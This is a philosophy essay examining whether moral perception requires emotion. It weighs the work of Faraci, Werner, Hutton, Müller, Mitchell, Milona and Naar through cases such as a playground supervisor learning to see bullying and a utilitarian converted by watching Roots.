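Faraci allows one possible exception. When Vera sees the bus, her experience of a bus may have the same content as her experience of certain shapes and colours, in which case she needs no background knowledge to get from one to the other. Perhaps an experience of suffering could likewise have the same content as an experience of wrongness. Faraci doubts it, because he thinks that however we experience a scene non-morally, we could always fail to experience it morally. The case of the practised bully supports this doubt, since he sees the smaller boy's misery perfectly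 well but it doesn't look wrong to him.

Replacing belief with emotion does not make the challenge easier to meet. Faraci says in a note that if a feeling led Norm from the scowl to the anger, we would still need to know how the feeling entitled him to make that connection. Similarly, if horror leads the supervisor from the boy's misery to the wrongness, we can ask why her horror is a good guide.

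### Learning without prior moral knowledge

Werner (2018), in *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge*, answers that a perceiver doesn't need to know any bridge principle. Faraci describes Werner's central example in *Moral Perception and the Reliability Challenge*. Werner can easily tell the sound of a piano from that of an acoustic guitar, but he can't say what the difference is. He has no beliefs about how he gets from tone and timbre to hearing a piano. His auditory system reliably takes him from one to the other using *subdoxastic* information, which operates below the level of belief.

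In 2015, Faraci considered whether reliability might be enough, and answered that whatever makes Norm's perception reliable must in some sense be available to him. The piano example seems to count against this, because most people who recognize the sound of a piano know what they are hearing but have no access to what makes them good at recognizing it.

By the spring, the supervisor may be in the same position. When asked how she knew about the two boys, she says the scuffle just looked nasty. If this is perceptual learning, exposure and practice have produced a lasting change in what she sees, and her current beliefs may make no difference to it. Suppose a book persuades her that all fighting is good for children. If her beliefs were shaping her experience, the scuffle should start to look innocent, but if she has undergone perceptual learning, it may still look nasty, just as a piano would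 still sound like a piano to someone who had come to doubt that pianos exist.

### What corrects the trainee

Exposure alone can't do all of this. By watching hundreds of scuffles, the supervisor might learn to sort them into two kinds, as someone might learn to tell two makes of piano apart without knowing which was which. To learn that one kind is bullying, she needs something to correct her. In Werner's account, we learn to see chairs through experience, rather than being born with a representation of them or working out what they are by reflection. We take various things for chairs, and experience reinforces some of these perceptions and undermines others, presumably depending on whether the things hold us when we sit on them.

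The supervisor can learn from events on the playground in much the same way. She lets a scuffle go, and ten minutes later she finds the smaller boy crying behind the bins. She breaks up another, and both boys complain that she has ruined their game. She can learn from this without feeling any emotion herself, although part of what she learns is how the children felt. But she learns only about the base properties, such as who was miserable and who had agreed to play, and not that making the boy miserable was wrong.

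For that, she might depend on an older colleague who says "that's not right, stop them" often enough for her to catch on. She would then be learning from labels, as a child learns from adults who say "piano". Faraci discusses someone who learns the concept of wrongness this way, by having wrong acts pointed out to her, and he replies that we would then have to explain how the people pointing them out knew they were wrong. He thinks that the word "bus" could have begun with someone pointing at a bus, but that the concept of wrongness couldn't have begun that way. Even so, the supervisor's own standard would have come from her colleague and not from her feelings.

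Werner mentions two other possibilities, which Faraci quotes. Perhaps moral perception builds on our affective system, which can represent people and events as attractive or aversive. On this view, the supervisor winces at the boy's face, and over time the scenes that made her wince come to look bad. Or perhaps the perceptual system has evolved to represent things as attractive or aversive on its own, because this helps us act quickly. Only the first possibility involves emotion, and Werner doesn't choose between them.

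Kłaput (2023), in *Aposterioryczny intuicjonizm etyczny a percepcja moralna*, argues that anyone who wants to base ethics on experience should respond to the problem of cognitive penetration by accepting some innate mechanism of moral perception. Kłaput thinks a mechanism based on emotion is the most promising. Training could then start from something like a baby's dislike of another baby's crying, which need not come from any belief about right and wrong. But an innate mechanism doesn't have to be emotional, as Werner's evolutionary suggestion shows.

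Even when emotion serves as a standard, it may itself need correction. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, grants that some people are brought up to have negative moral emotions about harmless but unusual sexual preferences. Likewise, a supervisor who feels disgust when a boy plays with dolls needs something to correct her disgust. It might be another emotion, such as sympathy for the boy, but it might also be the thought that he is doing no harm.

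So the standard for the base properties can come from events. The standard for wrongness can come from the trainee's emotions, but also from other people, reflection or an inborn tendency. None of these arguments shows that the standard for wrongness must come from emotion. They also don't show that emotion played no part in the history of the colleague who corrected the trainee, or that someone who had never felt anything could acquire the concept of wrongness.

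### Whether the training can be trusted

Faraci accepts that Werner may be right about background knowledge, but asks what makes the trained perceiver reliable. He imagines two people watching the cat burn. Sam has an intuition that burning cats is wrong and infers that this burning is wrong. Diane's perceptual system makes the same transition without her knowing it, so she just sees the burning as wrong. Now suppose that Sam got his intuition, and Diane her subdoxastic state, merely by growing up in a particular culture, and that Sam therefore doesn't know the burning is wrong. Faraci says that Diane surely doesn't know either, because she can't gain knowledge just by making the inference unconsciously.

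A supervisor trained in a school that punished children for speaking Welsh might come to hear something wrong in every Welsh sentence, as quickly and effortlessly as a supervisor today sees bullying. The speed and ease of her judgments would not be evidence that she had learned anything true.

Faraci thinks the comparison with chairs hides this problem. The features that cause us to see chairs are closely connected with what it is to be a chair, and we acquire our concept of a chair from those features. To be reliable about chairs, we may only need to apply the concept consistently. Among moral realists, he says, only analytic naturalists can easily say the same about wrongness, because they think some connections between moral and non-moral properties are a matter of what our concepts mean. Other realists have to explain how Diane's perceptual system learned the right connection. If it learned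 by correlating burning cats with earlier experiences of wrongness, the regress starts again inside the perceptual system.

The best reply is to let the regress end in a connection set up by training or an inborn tendency, which is neither a perception of wrongness nor a piece of knowledge. Faraci himself allows that if evolution has wired us to experience scowls as angry, our knowledge of someone's anger could still count as perceptual, even though nobody had to learn the connection by perceiving it. The same could hold for the supervisor. Her colleague's corrections, or some inborn tendency, may have connected the boy's misery with the look of wrongness. As long as that connection is reliable, she can perceive the wrongness without knowing a bridge principle or having perceived wrongness before.

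This reply doesn't explain *why* the connection is reliable, which is what Crow asked Audi. Giving this reply also means accepting Faraci's conclusion that perception gives moral realists no advantage over intuition on this point. But the reliability of horror needs the same explanation, so the lack of one is no reason to prefer emotional moral perception to the calm kind.

### Attention to what matters

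Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, propose a more modest account, on which the supervisor's visual experience need not represent wrongness. They claim that the mechanisms directing our perceptual attention tend to be sensitive to "moral difference-makers", and that changing what people attend to can change their moral judgements and decisions. A moral difference-maker is any feature of the surroundings that makes a moral difference in the situation, usually a non-moral one such as someone's wincing in pain. Almost any feature can qualify. The colour red rarely matters morally, but a traffic light's being red does when a car has just driven through it and hit a pedestrian.

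Vance and Werner take an example from Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman is standing near them with two full shopping bags. John is aware of the woman but pays her little attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Vance and Werner think trained attention can explain why people like Joan notice morally important features that others miss, recognize that a situation calls for moral thought before they apply any theory to it, and make fewer mistakes about such features. In the supervisor's case, her eyes go to the smaller boy's face, she picks out two boys and three onlookers as a single event among eighty running children, and she is seldom wrong about whether a smile is genuine.

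Hutton agrees that attention can explain all three, but he denies that it can explain moral knowledge. One reason is that much of what matters can't be seen or heard. Judging a racially coded remark properly requires knowing its social history. On the playground, a nickname may sound friendly to anyone who doesn't know that it mocks the boy's stammer.

Hutton's more important reason is that noticing every relevant non-moral fact would still not make someone aware of a moral one. Apart from trivial cases, it is doubtful that a moral conclusion can be validly inferred from purely non-moral premises. We therefore need some capacity besides attention to make us aware of moral properties. The practised bully is again an example, since he may attend to exactly what the supervisor attends to. Vance and Werner say that attention to the difference-makers allows "indirect detection" of moral properties,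 but to detect wrongness this way, someone must also take those features to make the act wrong.

Hutton's other objection concerns moral conversions, in which an experience leads someone to a moral belief that conflicts with what they believed before. As a young man, Leo Tolstoy believed in a theory of progress that sometimes justified capital punishment. Then, at an execution in Paris, he saw the head part from the body and heard it thump into the box, and he understood that no theory of progress could justify what he was watching. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads. Hutton argues that if Tolstoy had done no more than attend closely to facts like this, he would have kept applying his theory to them. Something with moral content must have conflicted with the theory, and Hutton thinks it was Tolstoy's horror.

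A similar change could happen to a supervisor who thinks that rough treatment toughens boys up. One lunchtime, she watches four of them hold a boy down and spit on him, and she can no longer believe it. Vance and Werner could reply that she now notices things she had never pictured, such as how long it goes on and how the boy tries to smile. People often know less about what they approve of than they think. But she could notice all these details and still think they were part of toughening him up. For the details to count against her theory, they have to strike her as mattering, and attention doesn't explain why they do.

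Hutton argues that conversions give us reason to accept *some* state with moral content, but don't show whether it is an emotion or a perception that represents wrongness. He prefers emotion because he thinks we have good evidence that people respond emotionally to moral situations and no good evidence that vision represents wrongness. Some conversions also happen slowly. In a case of Sarah McGrath's, which Faraci discusses, Alice believes on the authority of scripture that homosexuality is wrong. After getting to know Bob and Chuck, the couple next door, she gradually comes to believe that there is nothing wrong with their relationship, although she learns nothing about them that would make it permissible by her old principles. She has no surge of emotion like the horror that changed Tolstoy's mind, but she has probably become fond of her neighbours, so the case still involves feeling.

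### What directs attention

Hutton finally argues that emotion explains the trained attention itself. When something arouses an emotion, it captures and holds our attention while we take in more, and the emotion changes in response to what we find. For example, you start to get angry at an apparent insult, notice the speaker's wry smile, realize that the remark was a friendly joke and calm down. On this account, slight alarm draws the supervisor's eyes to the boy on the ground. The alarm fades if he is grinning, but otherwise it grows and she keeps watching. People whose emotions generally fit their situations will therefore tend to look at what matters.

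This is a believable account of how emotion can direct attention, but it doesn't show that nothing else can. A lifeguard scans a pool by a fixed routine and may feel nothing until someone is in trouble. The school could tell its supervisor on her first day to check the face of whoever is underneath, and after a few months she would do it without thinking. Hutton also accepts that some monitoring of the surroundings must come before the first emotional response, or nothing would set it off. The emotion may therefore be a response to something the supervisor has already noticed.

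Toribio thinks Vance and Werner have left open what drives attention, and she gives an answer that doesn't depend on emotion. On her view, our attention depends on which information comes to mind most readily, an ordering she calls a salience structure. She takes the idea from Jessie Munton's account of prejudice, on which a prejudiced person's information is organized too much around social categories. For example, a supervisor might think of the children mainly by which housing estate they come from. She watches the boys from the poor estate and misses the doctor's son, who is twisting someone's arm by the fence. A better supervisor's information is organized around who is vulnerable and who has been hurting whom, so she looks towards the fence.

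Toribio also argues that cognition explains most of the results in the experiments that Vance and Werner rely on. They accept that moral judgements and perceptual processing may shape each other over time, and she replies that if our judgements keep retraining our attention, the judgements explain more than the perception does. This is a reasonable objection to calling the skill perceptual, but it doesn't support Hutton's view, since the judgements that retrain attention could be calm.

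### Where emotion could still come in

The attentional account is the easiest of the three to imagine working without emotion. The lifeguard's routine could serve the supervisor well on a day when she felt nothing. But this account is also the least threatening to the exclusivity claim, because it doesn't require her experience to represent wrongness. A defender of the constitutive version can accept everything that Vance and Werner say about attention and add that she experiences the wrongness only when what she has noticed horrifies her.

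Cognitive penetration could work with or without emotion, because its definition allows both emotions and beliefs to shape experience. If the supervisor's horror made the scuffle look wrong, the causal version would be true of her. If a calm belief made it look wrong, she would perceive wrongness without emotion, and both the constitutive and the causal versions would be false. The second case would be hard to confirm, though, because a fast inference from the same belief would also explain her verdict.

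The best case for calm moral perception comes from perceptual learning, because what trains a perceptual system need not be present when the system is used. Someone who learned to recognize wasps by being stung can recognize one years later without any pain. Similarly, the supervisor may have learned what bullying looks like through her winces, and may now see it without wincing. The developmental version would then be true of her, while the constitutive and causal versions would be false. If she learned from her colleague's corrections instead, she may not have needed the winces even while she was learning. Werner's account permits both histories, but it can count against the constitutive and causal versions only if training changed how the scuffle looks to her, and not just how quickly she judges it.

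## Whether emotions respond to value already noticed

Hutton accepts, as nearly everyone in this debate would, that an observer must notice something before feeling an emotion such as alarm. Some philosophers argue that what the observer notices must include the *value* of what is happening, such as its danger or injustice. If so, emotion can't be how we first become aware of value.

Suppose a café manager miscounts the till and takes the missing money out of a waitress's wages. Tom, a waiter who saw him miscount, becomes indignant. The priority argument applies to Tom as follows:

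1. Tom's indignation is a response to an apparent injustice.
2. Nobody can respond to something without already being aware of it.
3. So Tom was aware of an apparent injustice before he became indignant.
4. So this awareness was not his indignation.

The injustice need only be apparent, because Tom may be wrong about the till. Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-emotional value awareness and the content-priority view*, argues that nobody has yet given a persuasive account of the awareness of value that is supposed to precede emotion. Müller (2021), in *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion*, replies that we can't make sense of emotions without it.

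### Two kinds of response

The second step is false of some responses. As Müller points out, sunburn is the skin's response to sunlight, and skin isn't aware of anything. But when a chess player moves her queen in response to her opponent's pawn, she must have seen the pawn move, because the pawn's move is her *reason* for moving the queen. Müller thinks emotions are responses of the second kind. Tom is indignant for a reason, so he must already have been aware of that reason.

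Tom's reason might just be that the manager miscounted and the waitress is paying for it. Müller replies that facts like these are reasons for an emotion only because they are connected with some value. An aggressive dog's sharp teeth give a visitor reason to fear it because they make it dangerous. An owner who relies on the dog to guard her property may have reason to be content with the same teeth, because they keep the property safe. Müller concludes that we can understand the visitor's fear only if we suppose that the dog already struck her as dangerous.

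He compares emotions with actions such as thanking and criticizing. You can't criticize someone unless you take them to have done something wrong. Similarly, he thinks being indignant is taking a stand against something because of what seems bad about it. If Tom had seen nothing bad in the deduction, we couldn't understand how he could be indignant *about* it.

The example of the dog doesn't establish this much. The visitor and the owner may react differently because the visitor cares about her safety and the owner about her property. Given these concerns, the sight of the dog's teeth might frighten the visitor and reassure the owner without either of them first noticing a value.

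Müller also relies on the principle that something is your reason only if you take it to be a reason. That seems right, but taking it to be a reason need not be a separate, earlier state. In another of his examples, Mary believes that it will rain because the sky is grey. She has to see the grey sky first, but she doesn't need an earlier thought that grey skies are a reason to expect rain. If we had to approve every step in our thinking beforehand, we would have to approve that approval too, and so on, and we would never conclude anything. Likewise, becoming indignant about the deduction might be Tom's way of taking it to be unjust.

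### Judgements, perceptions and feelings of value

Even if some awareness of value precedes emotion, it may still involve affect. Defenders of the priority argument disagree about what this awareness is, and only some of their answers would support the view that we can perceive injustice without feeling anything.

The simplest answer is that Tom first judges the deduction unjust. Mitchell finds similar views in Anthony Kenny and William Lyons. A judgement need not involve affect, but it isn't a perception either, and Tom may have inferred it from a principle. Mitchell adds that babies and animals have emotions although they probably can't make evaluative judgements. He also imagines a woman who grows up in a bare grey room and is flown to the Grand Canyon at eighteen. She is overcome with awe, although she has never had a concept of the awesome.

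Kevin Mulligan's answer is a *feeling of value*, which he distinguishes from an emotion. On his view, as Mitchell reports it, a person can be struck by how funny a joke is without reacting affectively, and may then laugh only mechanically. Being struck by the joke's funniness is the feeling of value, and amusement is an emotional reaction to it. Likewise, Tom would first feel the injustice of the deduction and then react with indignation. Mulligan also points to the way people talk. Someone who says "How sad I am!" reports an emotion, but someone who says "How unjust!" seems to express a felt awareness of injustice without saying anything about their own emotions.

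If Mulligan is right, the constitutive version of the exclusivity claim is false, because people can experience injustice before they have any emotion about it. But a calm observer would still have to *feel* the injustice. Mulligan denies that this feeling is an affective reaction, which leaves open whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Peter Poellner, whom Mitchell quotes, finds a different view in Max Scheler, that we experience something's value by feeling approval or disapproval of it, and that no experience could present the value openly without some such feeling. Felt disapproval is certainly affect, though it may fall short of a full emotion.

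Müller's answer has varied. In *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes* (2017), he mainly denies that emotions make us aware of values. According to Mitchell, he considers there whether the awareness that precedes emotion is a feeling of value or a perception of something under an aspect that reflects our concerns, as when a swimmer sees a current as a threat. In the 2021 paper, he defends the second option, which he calls evaluative "seeing-as". He also says that the priority argument can succeed without a detailed account of the earlier state. Seeing a deduction *as* unjust might be free of affect, so his view allows for calm moral perception, but he doesn't show that it occurs.

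Dokic and Lemaire (2013), in *Are emotions perceptions of value?*, argue that what an emotion itself presents is non-evaluative, and that if it seems to present a value, something outside the emotion has enriched it. They consider two kinds of value that emotions might present. Being fearsome depends on how we respond, as colours may, while being dangerous does not. They argue that emotions don't openly present values of either kind. On this view, Tom's indignation might seem to reveal an injustice only because he brings the idea of injustice to it. He could do so through a belief that involves no affect. But such a belief isn't a perception of injustice, so the view counts against emotional moral perception while giving little support to moral perception without emotion.

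### Mitchell's case against prior awareness

Mitchell argues that the earlier awareness has to be conscious, at least in typical cases. Defenders of the priority argument appeal to how emotions feel, and Tom's indignation can't feel like a response to something he was never conscious of. Mitchell doesn't think background awareness, such as your awareness of the chair while you concentrate on writing an email, is enough either. A vague background sense of danger would explain general anxiety better than it would explain fear of a particular dog. So he thinks Tom would have to attend to the injustice before becoming indignant.

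This means that appraisal theories in psychology don't support the priority argument, even though they hold that an evaluation, or appraisal, of the situation causes the emotion. Mitchell says that psychologists usually take these appraisals to be automatic and unconscious. An unconscious appraisal could cause Tom's indignation, and the indignation could still be his first *experience* of the injustice.

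It is hard to find a calm, conscious perception of value just before an emotion. Mitchell describes a pilot calmly checking that the runway is clear. The pilot is concerned about safety, but Mitchell doubts that this concern is part of what the pilot sees. He then imagines a pedestrian who leaps out of the way of a swerving car. If the pedestrian saw the car as dangerous, there was no obvious moment when he perceived the danger but was not yet afraid. Mitchell concludes that when a perception clearly has the right evaluative content, we can't easily tell it apart from the emotion.

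But he chose one case in which nothing goes wrong and another so dangerous that it would terrify almost anyone. A pilot who sees another plane on the runway might pull up at once and only afterwards begin to shake. We can't tell from this description whether the pilot saw the danger before feeling fear or reacted to the plane's position without any experience of danger.

Mitchell's replies to Mulligan are also uneven. He is right that "How terrifying!" has the same form as "How unjust!" and plainly reports an emotion, so the wording of such exclamations doesn't settle whether they report emotions. He also suggests that someone who gets a joke without laughing may be mildly amused, which is often true. His example of the *Mona Lisa* is less convincing. He says it wouldn't make sense to tell a friend that the painting struck him as beautiful but didn't move him. Yet people quite often say such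 things, for example after a long day in the Louvre. Mitchell suggests in a note that finding a painting beautiful without being moved may be like a dispassionate critic's intellectual intuition. That is possible, and Crow suspected the same of Audi's onlooker.

Mitchell himself proposes that we need to notice only the *non-evaluative* features before we feel the emotion. For example, you might hear Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, be overcome with joy, and experience the music as joyous through that joy. You need to hear the music first, but you don't need to have noticed its joyousness. Likewise, Tom has to know about the miscount and the deduction, but he might first experience the injustice by being indignant about it.

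According to de Sousa's *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?* (2022), Müller finds theories like this incoherent because they require an emotion to apprehend a value and respond to it at the same time. Mitchell can answer that Tom had to notice the deduction before responding to it, but did not have to notice its injustice first, because he apprehends the injustice in responding to the deduction.

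Müller accepts that sudden emotions don't seem to follow an earlier perception of value. He thinks they happen too fast for us to notice the perception at the time, but that we can find it afterwards. Someone terrified by a car can remember the incident and imagine the car further away, slower or turning aside, until it "clicks" that what frightened them was that they might not get clear in time. They then understand their terror as a response to a threat. This exercise is a good way to find out what the terror depended on, but it can't show that a perception of danger came first. The same changes would have removed the terror if it had been a direct response to the car's speed and distance.

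Furtak (2022) takes the opposite view to Müller's. He argues that you can know a fact without being aware of what it means to you, and that you really register a loss only through an emotional reaction such as grief. Someone may know for days that a friend has died before the loss sinks in. This describes many bereavements well, but it doesn't follow that we need emotion to register every kind of value. A waitress who finds money missing from her wages may recognize the injustice long before she has any feelings about it.

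The priority argument is therefore inconclusive. Its second step is true of the deduction, which Tom had to know about, but Müller hasn't shown that it is true of the injustice. Mitchell hasn't ruled out that a calm awareness of value sometimes comes before emotion. He claims only that defenders of such awareness have yet to describe it persuasively.

### What an emotion can add to its basis

A related objection doesn't depend on the priority argument. Philosophers call the perceptions, beliefs and memories that an emotion responds to its *cognitive base*. Suppose Tom didn't see the miscount, and believes it happened only because of a baseless rumour. His indignation is then unjustified, and it can't justify him in believing that the manager acted unjustly. Milona and Naar report in *Sentimental Perceptualism and the Challenge from Cognitive Bases* that Michael Brady, Julien Deonna and Fabrice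 Teroni think cognitive bases justify emotions as well as causing them. This would make emotions more like judgements than perceptions, since we don't normally have to justify perceptions. It may then seem that Tom's indignation can't justify more than the beliefs and perceptions behind it already do.

Robert Cowan replies that an emotion can add justification of its own even though it depends on its basis. Milona and Naar, citing Cowan, call an emotion an immediate source of justification for a belief if it doesn't get its justifying power from another state that already justifies *the same belief*. Tom's knowledge of the miscount justifies him in believing that the waitress is paying for someone else's mistake. That knowledge alone doesn't justify him in believing that this is unjust, but his indignation may supply the missing justification.

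Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, gives a similar account of what makes an emotion justified. The person must respond fittingly to some non-moral information, but doesn't need a moral belief that is already justified. If this is right, the rumour case shows that bad information can make an emotion unjustified, but not that good information is enough to justify one. Hutton still has to explain what makes a response fitting.

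Milona and Naar's first reply to the objection is "So what?" You can't fear a bear unless you already think there is one, but you can fear it without having thought about your reasons to avoid it. Your awareness of those reasons can therefore come from the fear itself.

Milona and Naar also answer Ralph Wedgwood, who has a doubt like Harman's about whether values cause our emotions. In their example, a mother arrives early at school and finds her son's classmates mocking and pushing him. What she sees, together with her disposition to get angry at such things, seems to explain her anger completely. Milona and Naar reply that one could say the same of vision. When you look at the round opening of a jar, the light on your retinas and the workings of your visual system explain why it looks round. But the roundness is also a cause, since the opening would not normally have looked round if it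 had been square. The mother would have been just as angry if the children had taunted her son for being tall, so her anger depends on her seeing something of a certain kind, not on the pushing in particular. Perhaps she wouldn't have seen anything of that kind if she had had no reason to help him.

This comparison may answer Wedgwood, but it doesn't remove the worry about justification. Tom's belief about the till can be unjustified in a way that the light on your retinas can't. Milona and Naar themselves say that emotions based on beliefs, especially beliefs acquired from other people, need separate treatment. Cowan's reply is more useful for those emotions.

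Cowan's reply works best if the basis is entirely non-moral, so it would be in trouble if the priority argument were sound. Milona and Naar present this problem as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that emotions are the basic source of moral knowledge but always need earlier evaluative states. If the earlier awareness of injustice is already justified, or can itself justify beliefs, then moral knowledge has a source other than emotion. If the awareness is not justified and cannot justify beliefs, we have no explanation of how indignation could justify anything. In *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously*, Milona discusses similar objections from Brady and András Szigeti, who accept that emotions help us gain moral knowledge but argue that we must also have another way to gain it.

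Milona and Naar avoid the dilemma by claiming that a core set of basic emotions, candidates for which include fear, anger and sadness, don't require evaluative concepts. They cite Jesse Prinz for the view that indignation is not basic, because it requires the concept of injustice. This makes indignation the most favourable case for the priority argument, and perhaps a misleading one. But even if indignation requires the concept of injustice, someone might first apply that concept to a situation in becoming indignant about it.

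### What the argument would establish

If the priority argument were sound, its effect on the constitutive version would depend on what kind of awareness came before the emotion. If Tom calmly saw the deduction as unjust, the constitutive version would be false, and he would have had the kind of experience that non-emotional theories describe. If he felt the injustice in the way Mulligan describes, the constitutive version would be false of emotion, but the corresponding claim about affect might be true. If he only judged that the deduction was unjust, the argument would not have shown that he *perceived* the injustice, and on Müller's view his indignation wouldn't be a perception of it either.

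The causal version might still be true. The argument implies that indignation can't make Tom aware of the injustice, but a different emotion could. Pity for the waitress might make the deduction look unjust to him before he becomes indignant. Hutton's 2024 paper defends a mechanism of this general kind, in which moral emotions change how things look. His example is George Orwell, who watched a condemned man step around a puddle on the way to the gallows and wrote that he saw the "unspeakable wrongness" of cutting a life short.

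A defender of the priority argument could reply that Tom's pity is presumably a response to the waitress's misfortune, which is also a kind of value, so he must have noticed that value before he pitied her. If every emotion requires an earlier awareness of value, the first emotion in a series follows an awareness that no emotion in the series produced. The causal version would then be false of value in general. It could still be true of wrongness, if people always need pity or some other emotion to get from noticing a misfortune to perceiving a wrong.

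The same reasoning applies to the developmental version. If the argument holds for every emotion, a baby's first fright must have followed an awareness of danger that did not come from emotion. This is hard to believe of a baby startled by a slammed door, who may have noticed only the bang. Even if it is true, the developmental version could still hold for wrongness. A child might be able to notice danger from birth but need years of pity, anger and guilt before they can notice an injustice.

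## Imagined cases with the emotion removed

To find out what emotion contributes to a moral experience, we can imagine the experience without the emotion and ask what is left. Hutton does this in *Moral Experience*, as his main argument for the claim that moral experiences are emotions. He also imagines the reverse, removing the sights and sounds and keeping the emotion.

Hutton prefers to start from conversions like Tolstoy's at the guillotine, in which someone ends up with a belief that their own principles contradict. Such a belief is hard to explain as an inference from those principles. The burning cat is a weaker starting case because your judgement about it might come from a principle you already hold.

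### Fred, Barney and Wilma

In 1983, Richard Werner (not the Preston Werner who wrote about pianos and chairs) described an imaginary man named Fred. Fred is a utilitarian, so he thinks the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. He has read the objection that utilitarianism would sometimes permit slavery, and he accepts that it would. He thinks slavery has been unjustified in most actual societies but would be justified in the few cases where it prevented great enough evils. Then he watches *Roots*, a 1977 television series about slavery in America, and decides that slavery is obviously wrong and that a theory permitting it must be false.

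Fred already knew what his theory implied, so he hasn't just discovered a contradiction in it. Nicholas Sturgeon suggested that Fred must have unconsciously held anti-utilitarian principles all along, and that he converted by working out the conflict between them and his theory. Hutton finds this uncharitable, because it would mean that anyone who gives up a moral theory had contradictory beliefs beforehand. He also doubts that watching *Roots* merely reminded Fred of an abstract principle he had overlooked, since Fred had thought about such principles at length. The series seems to have given Fred something that thinking about slavery had not.

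Viewers typically found *Roots* horrifying and moving, and we naturally imagine that Fred did too. Hutton then asks us to imagine Barney, who starts with the same beliefs as Fred and watches the same programme. Barney follows the story and understands what the characters think and feel, but feels nothing himself. Hutton expects Barney to remain a utilitarian, and cites evidence that people like him struggle to make moral judgements without rules to apply.

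Wilma also starts out with Fred's beliefs, but she reads the novel on which the series was based. It horrifies and moves her as the series did Fred, and she too concludes that slavery is always wrong. All she has seen is words on a page. (Fred only saw actors on a screen, but Hutton says we can replace him with an eighteenth-century utilitarian who witnesses slavery in person.)

David McNaughton gives the case of Pius, who condemns all unmarried couples who live together. Pius gets to know a couple who move in next door, and he admires them greatly. He then learns that they are unmarried because one of them can't get a divorce from an earlier, unhappy marriage. Pius finds that he can't see their relationship as wrong, and he gives up his blanket condemnation. Hutton adds a man called Benedict, who has the same neighbours and thinks they seem all right but never warms to them. When Benedict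 hears that they are unmarried, he will probably conclude that they are living in sin. If Pius had never met the couple but had become just as fond of them through letters, he would presumably still have changed his mind.

Hutton finds the same pattern in the case of the burning cat. You can be horrified by a written description of such an act. And Frank, the narrator of Iain Banks's novel *The Wasp Factory*, describes setting fire to a family of rabbits in detail, without emotion and without any sense that he is doing wrong. Hutton draws three observations from these cases:

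1. The moral experience comes with an emotional reaction.
2. If we remove the emotion, the moral experience disappears.
3. If we keep the emotion but remove all perception of the events, the moral experience remains.

### Emotion or a perception caused by emotion

If moral experiences are emotions, we should expect all three observations. A perceptual intuitionist can explain the first two by adopting the causal version of the exclusivity claim. The cruelty Fred sees on the screen horrifies him, and his horror makes him see it as wrong. Barney feels no horror, so nothing makes him see the cruelty as wrong. Hutton thinks this explanation is worse than his own because it is less simple, makes the moral perception redundant and is less plausible.

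The view that emotions produce moral perceptions is less simple than emotional intuitionism because it requires everything that emotional intuitionism does, plus a mechanism for producing those perceptions. The extra perception also seems unnecessary. Fred's horror already presents slavery as having some terrible moral quality, and people often form evaluative beliefs by consulting their emotions, so his horror could lead directly to his new belief.

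People react emotionally to what they see and read, and there is good evidence that emotions influence moral judgement, but Hutton says there is no evidence that emotions produce perceptions with moral content. The idea that they do is least plausible in Wilma's case. You can't see something as a pine tree without seeing its shape and colour, and similarly, it is unclear how Wilma could literally perceive an act as wrong without seeing or hearing anybody do it.

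Hutton's objection about Tolstoy also applies to the suggestion that emotion only helped Fred notice the facts that matter, because Fred already knew that slavery causes terrible suffering. Hutton grants that noticing such facts could explain how a wildfire changes the mind of someone who had overlooked the suffering that climate change causes.

These comparisons favour the constitutive version over the causal one, but not decisively. People often learn the same fact in two ways, as when you see the rain and also feel it on your face. If we had independent evidence that vision represents wrongness, it would hardly matter that emotion could have represented it alone. The comparisons also count only against opponents who accept that the moral experience disappears when the emotion does. Audi would not accept this, because he thinks a sense of injustice need not be emotional. Hutton's case against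 a view like Audi's therefore depends mainly on Barney, Benedict and Frank.

### Whether conversions are a fair sample

Conversions may be a biased sample of moral experiences, because it probably takes a powerful experience to overturn a conviction that someone has held and defended for years. Similarly, someone who studied hearing using only the sounds that had woken people up would find that nearly all of them were loud. A calm moral experience would be more likely when no conviction had to be overturned, as when an experienced relief worker notices an unfair share.

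Hutton sensibly chooses conversions because they make inference an unlikely explanation. But his method therefore has trouble detecting calm moral perception, even if it is common. If the relief worker's judgement agrees with her principles, we can always say that she inferred it from them. Hutton does discuss one calm judge, a teacher whom rudeness no longer bothers, and offers ways to explain the case without giving up his view. These let him avoid the calm cases, but a reason to doubt that they are genuine would be more useful.

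Michael DePaul has described several experiences that convert people to a new moral outlook, and according to Hutton, he doubts that all of them involve emotion. Hutton is confident that his own view can account for all of DePaul's cases, but he doesn't go through them.

It is also unclear whether the emotions in these cases have the right content. On Hutton's view, an emotion represents its object as having some value, and the new belief rests on that representation. Pius's admiration presents his neighbours as admirable. But his new belief is that they are not doing wrong by living together, and admirable people can do wrong. Perhaps he notices that he feels no disapproval of them and takes that as a sign that there is nothing to disapprove of. But then his belief would rest on the absence of an emotion, or on an inference from that absence.

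Fred's case has a related problem. He already believed that slavery was unjustified in most actual societies, so he could have condemned everything he saw on the screen and stayed a utilitarian. He has to change his mind about slavery that does more good than harm, which *Roots* does not show. His horror might be directed at slavery in general, and it might make it seem that no benefit to others could outweigh the suffering of enslaved people. That is a believable account of how he changes his mind, but it takes him from cruelties he has witnessed to a conclusion about cases he has only imagined, and an inference or an intuition could explain part of that step.

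### What else Barney lacks

Hutton stipulates that Barney feels nothing, but he only predicts that Barney would remain a utilitarian, and that prediction is only as reliable as the clinical evidence behind it. The prediction also concerns what Barney believes afterwards, not what he experiences at the time. Slavery might still look wrong to him while he continues to trust his theory, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Hutton concludes that we no longer have a reason to think that Barney has a moral experience. This is fair, but it is weaker than the claim that the experience has disappeared.

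Suppose the prediction is right and Barney experiences nothing moral. Hutton thinks that only someone without normal emotional capacities could plausibly watch these scenes unmoved, so he imagines Barney as lacking those capacities altogether. Barney therefore differs from Fred in more than what he feels while watching. If he has always lacked these capacities, he has also missed years of pity, guilt and shame. Someone who has never had a Spanish lesson can't follow the news in Spanish, but this doesn't show that following the news *consists* in having a lesson. We would expect Barney to fail if people need emotion to learn to perceive wrongness but can later perceive it without emotion, so his failure supports the developmental version at least as well as the other two.

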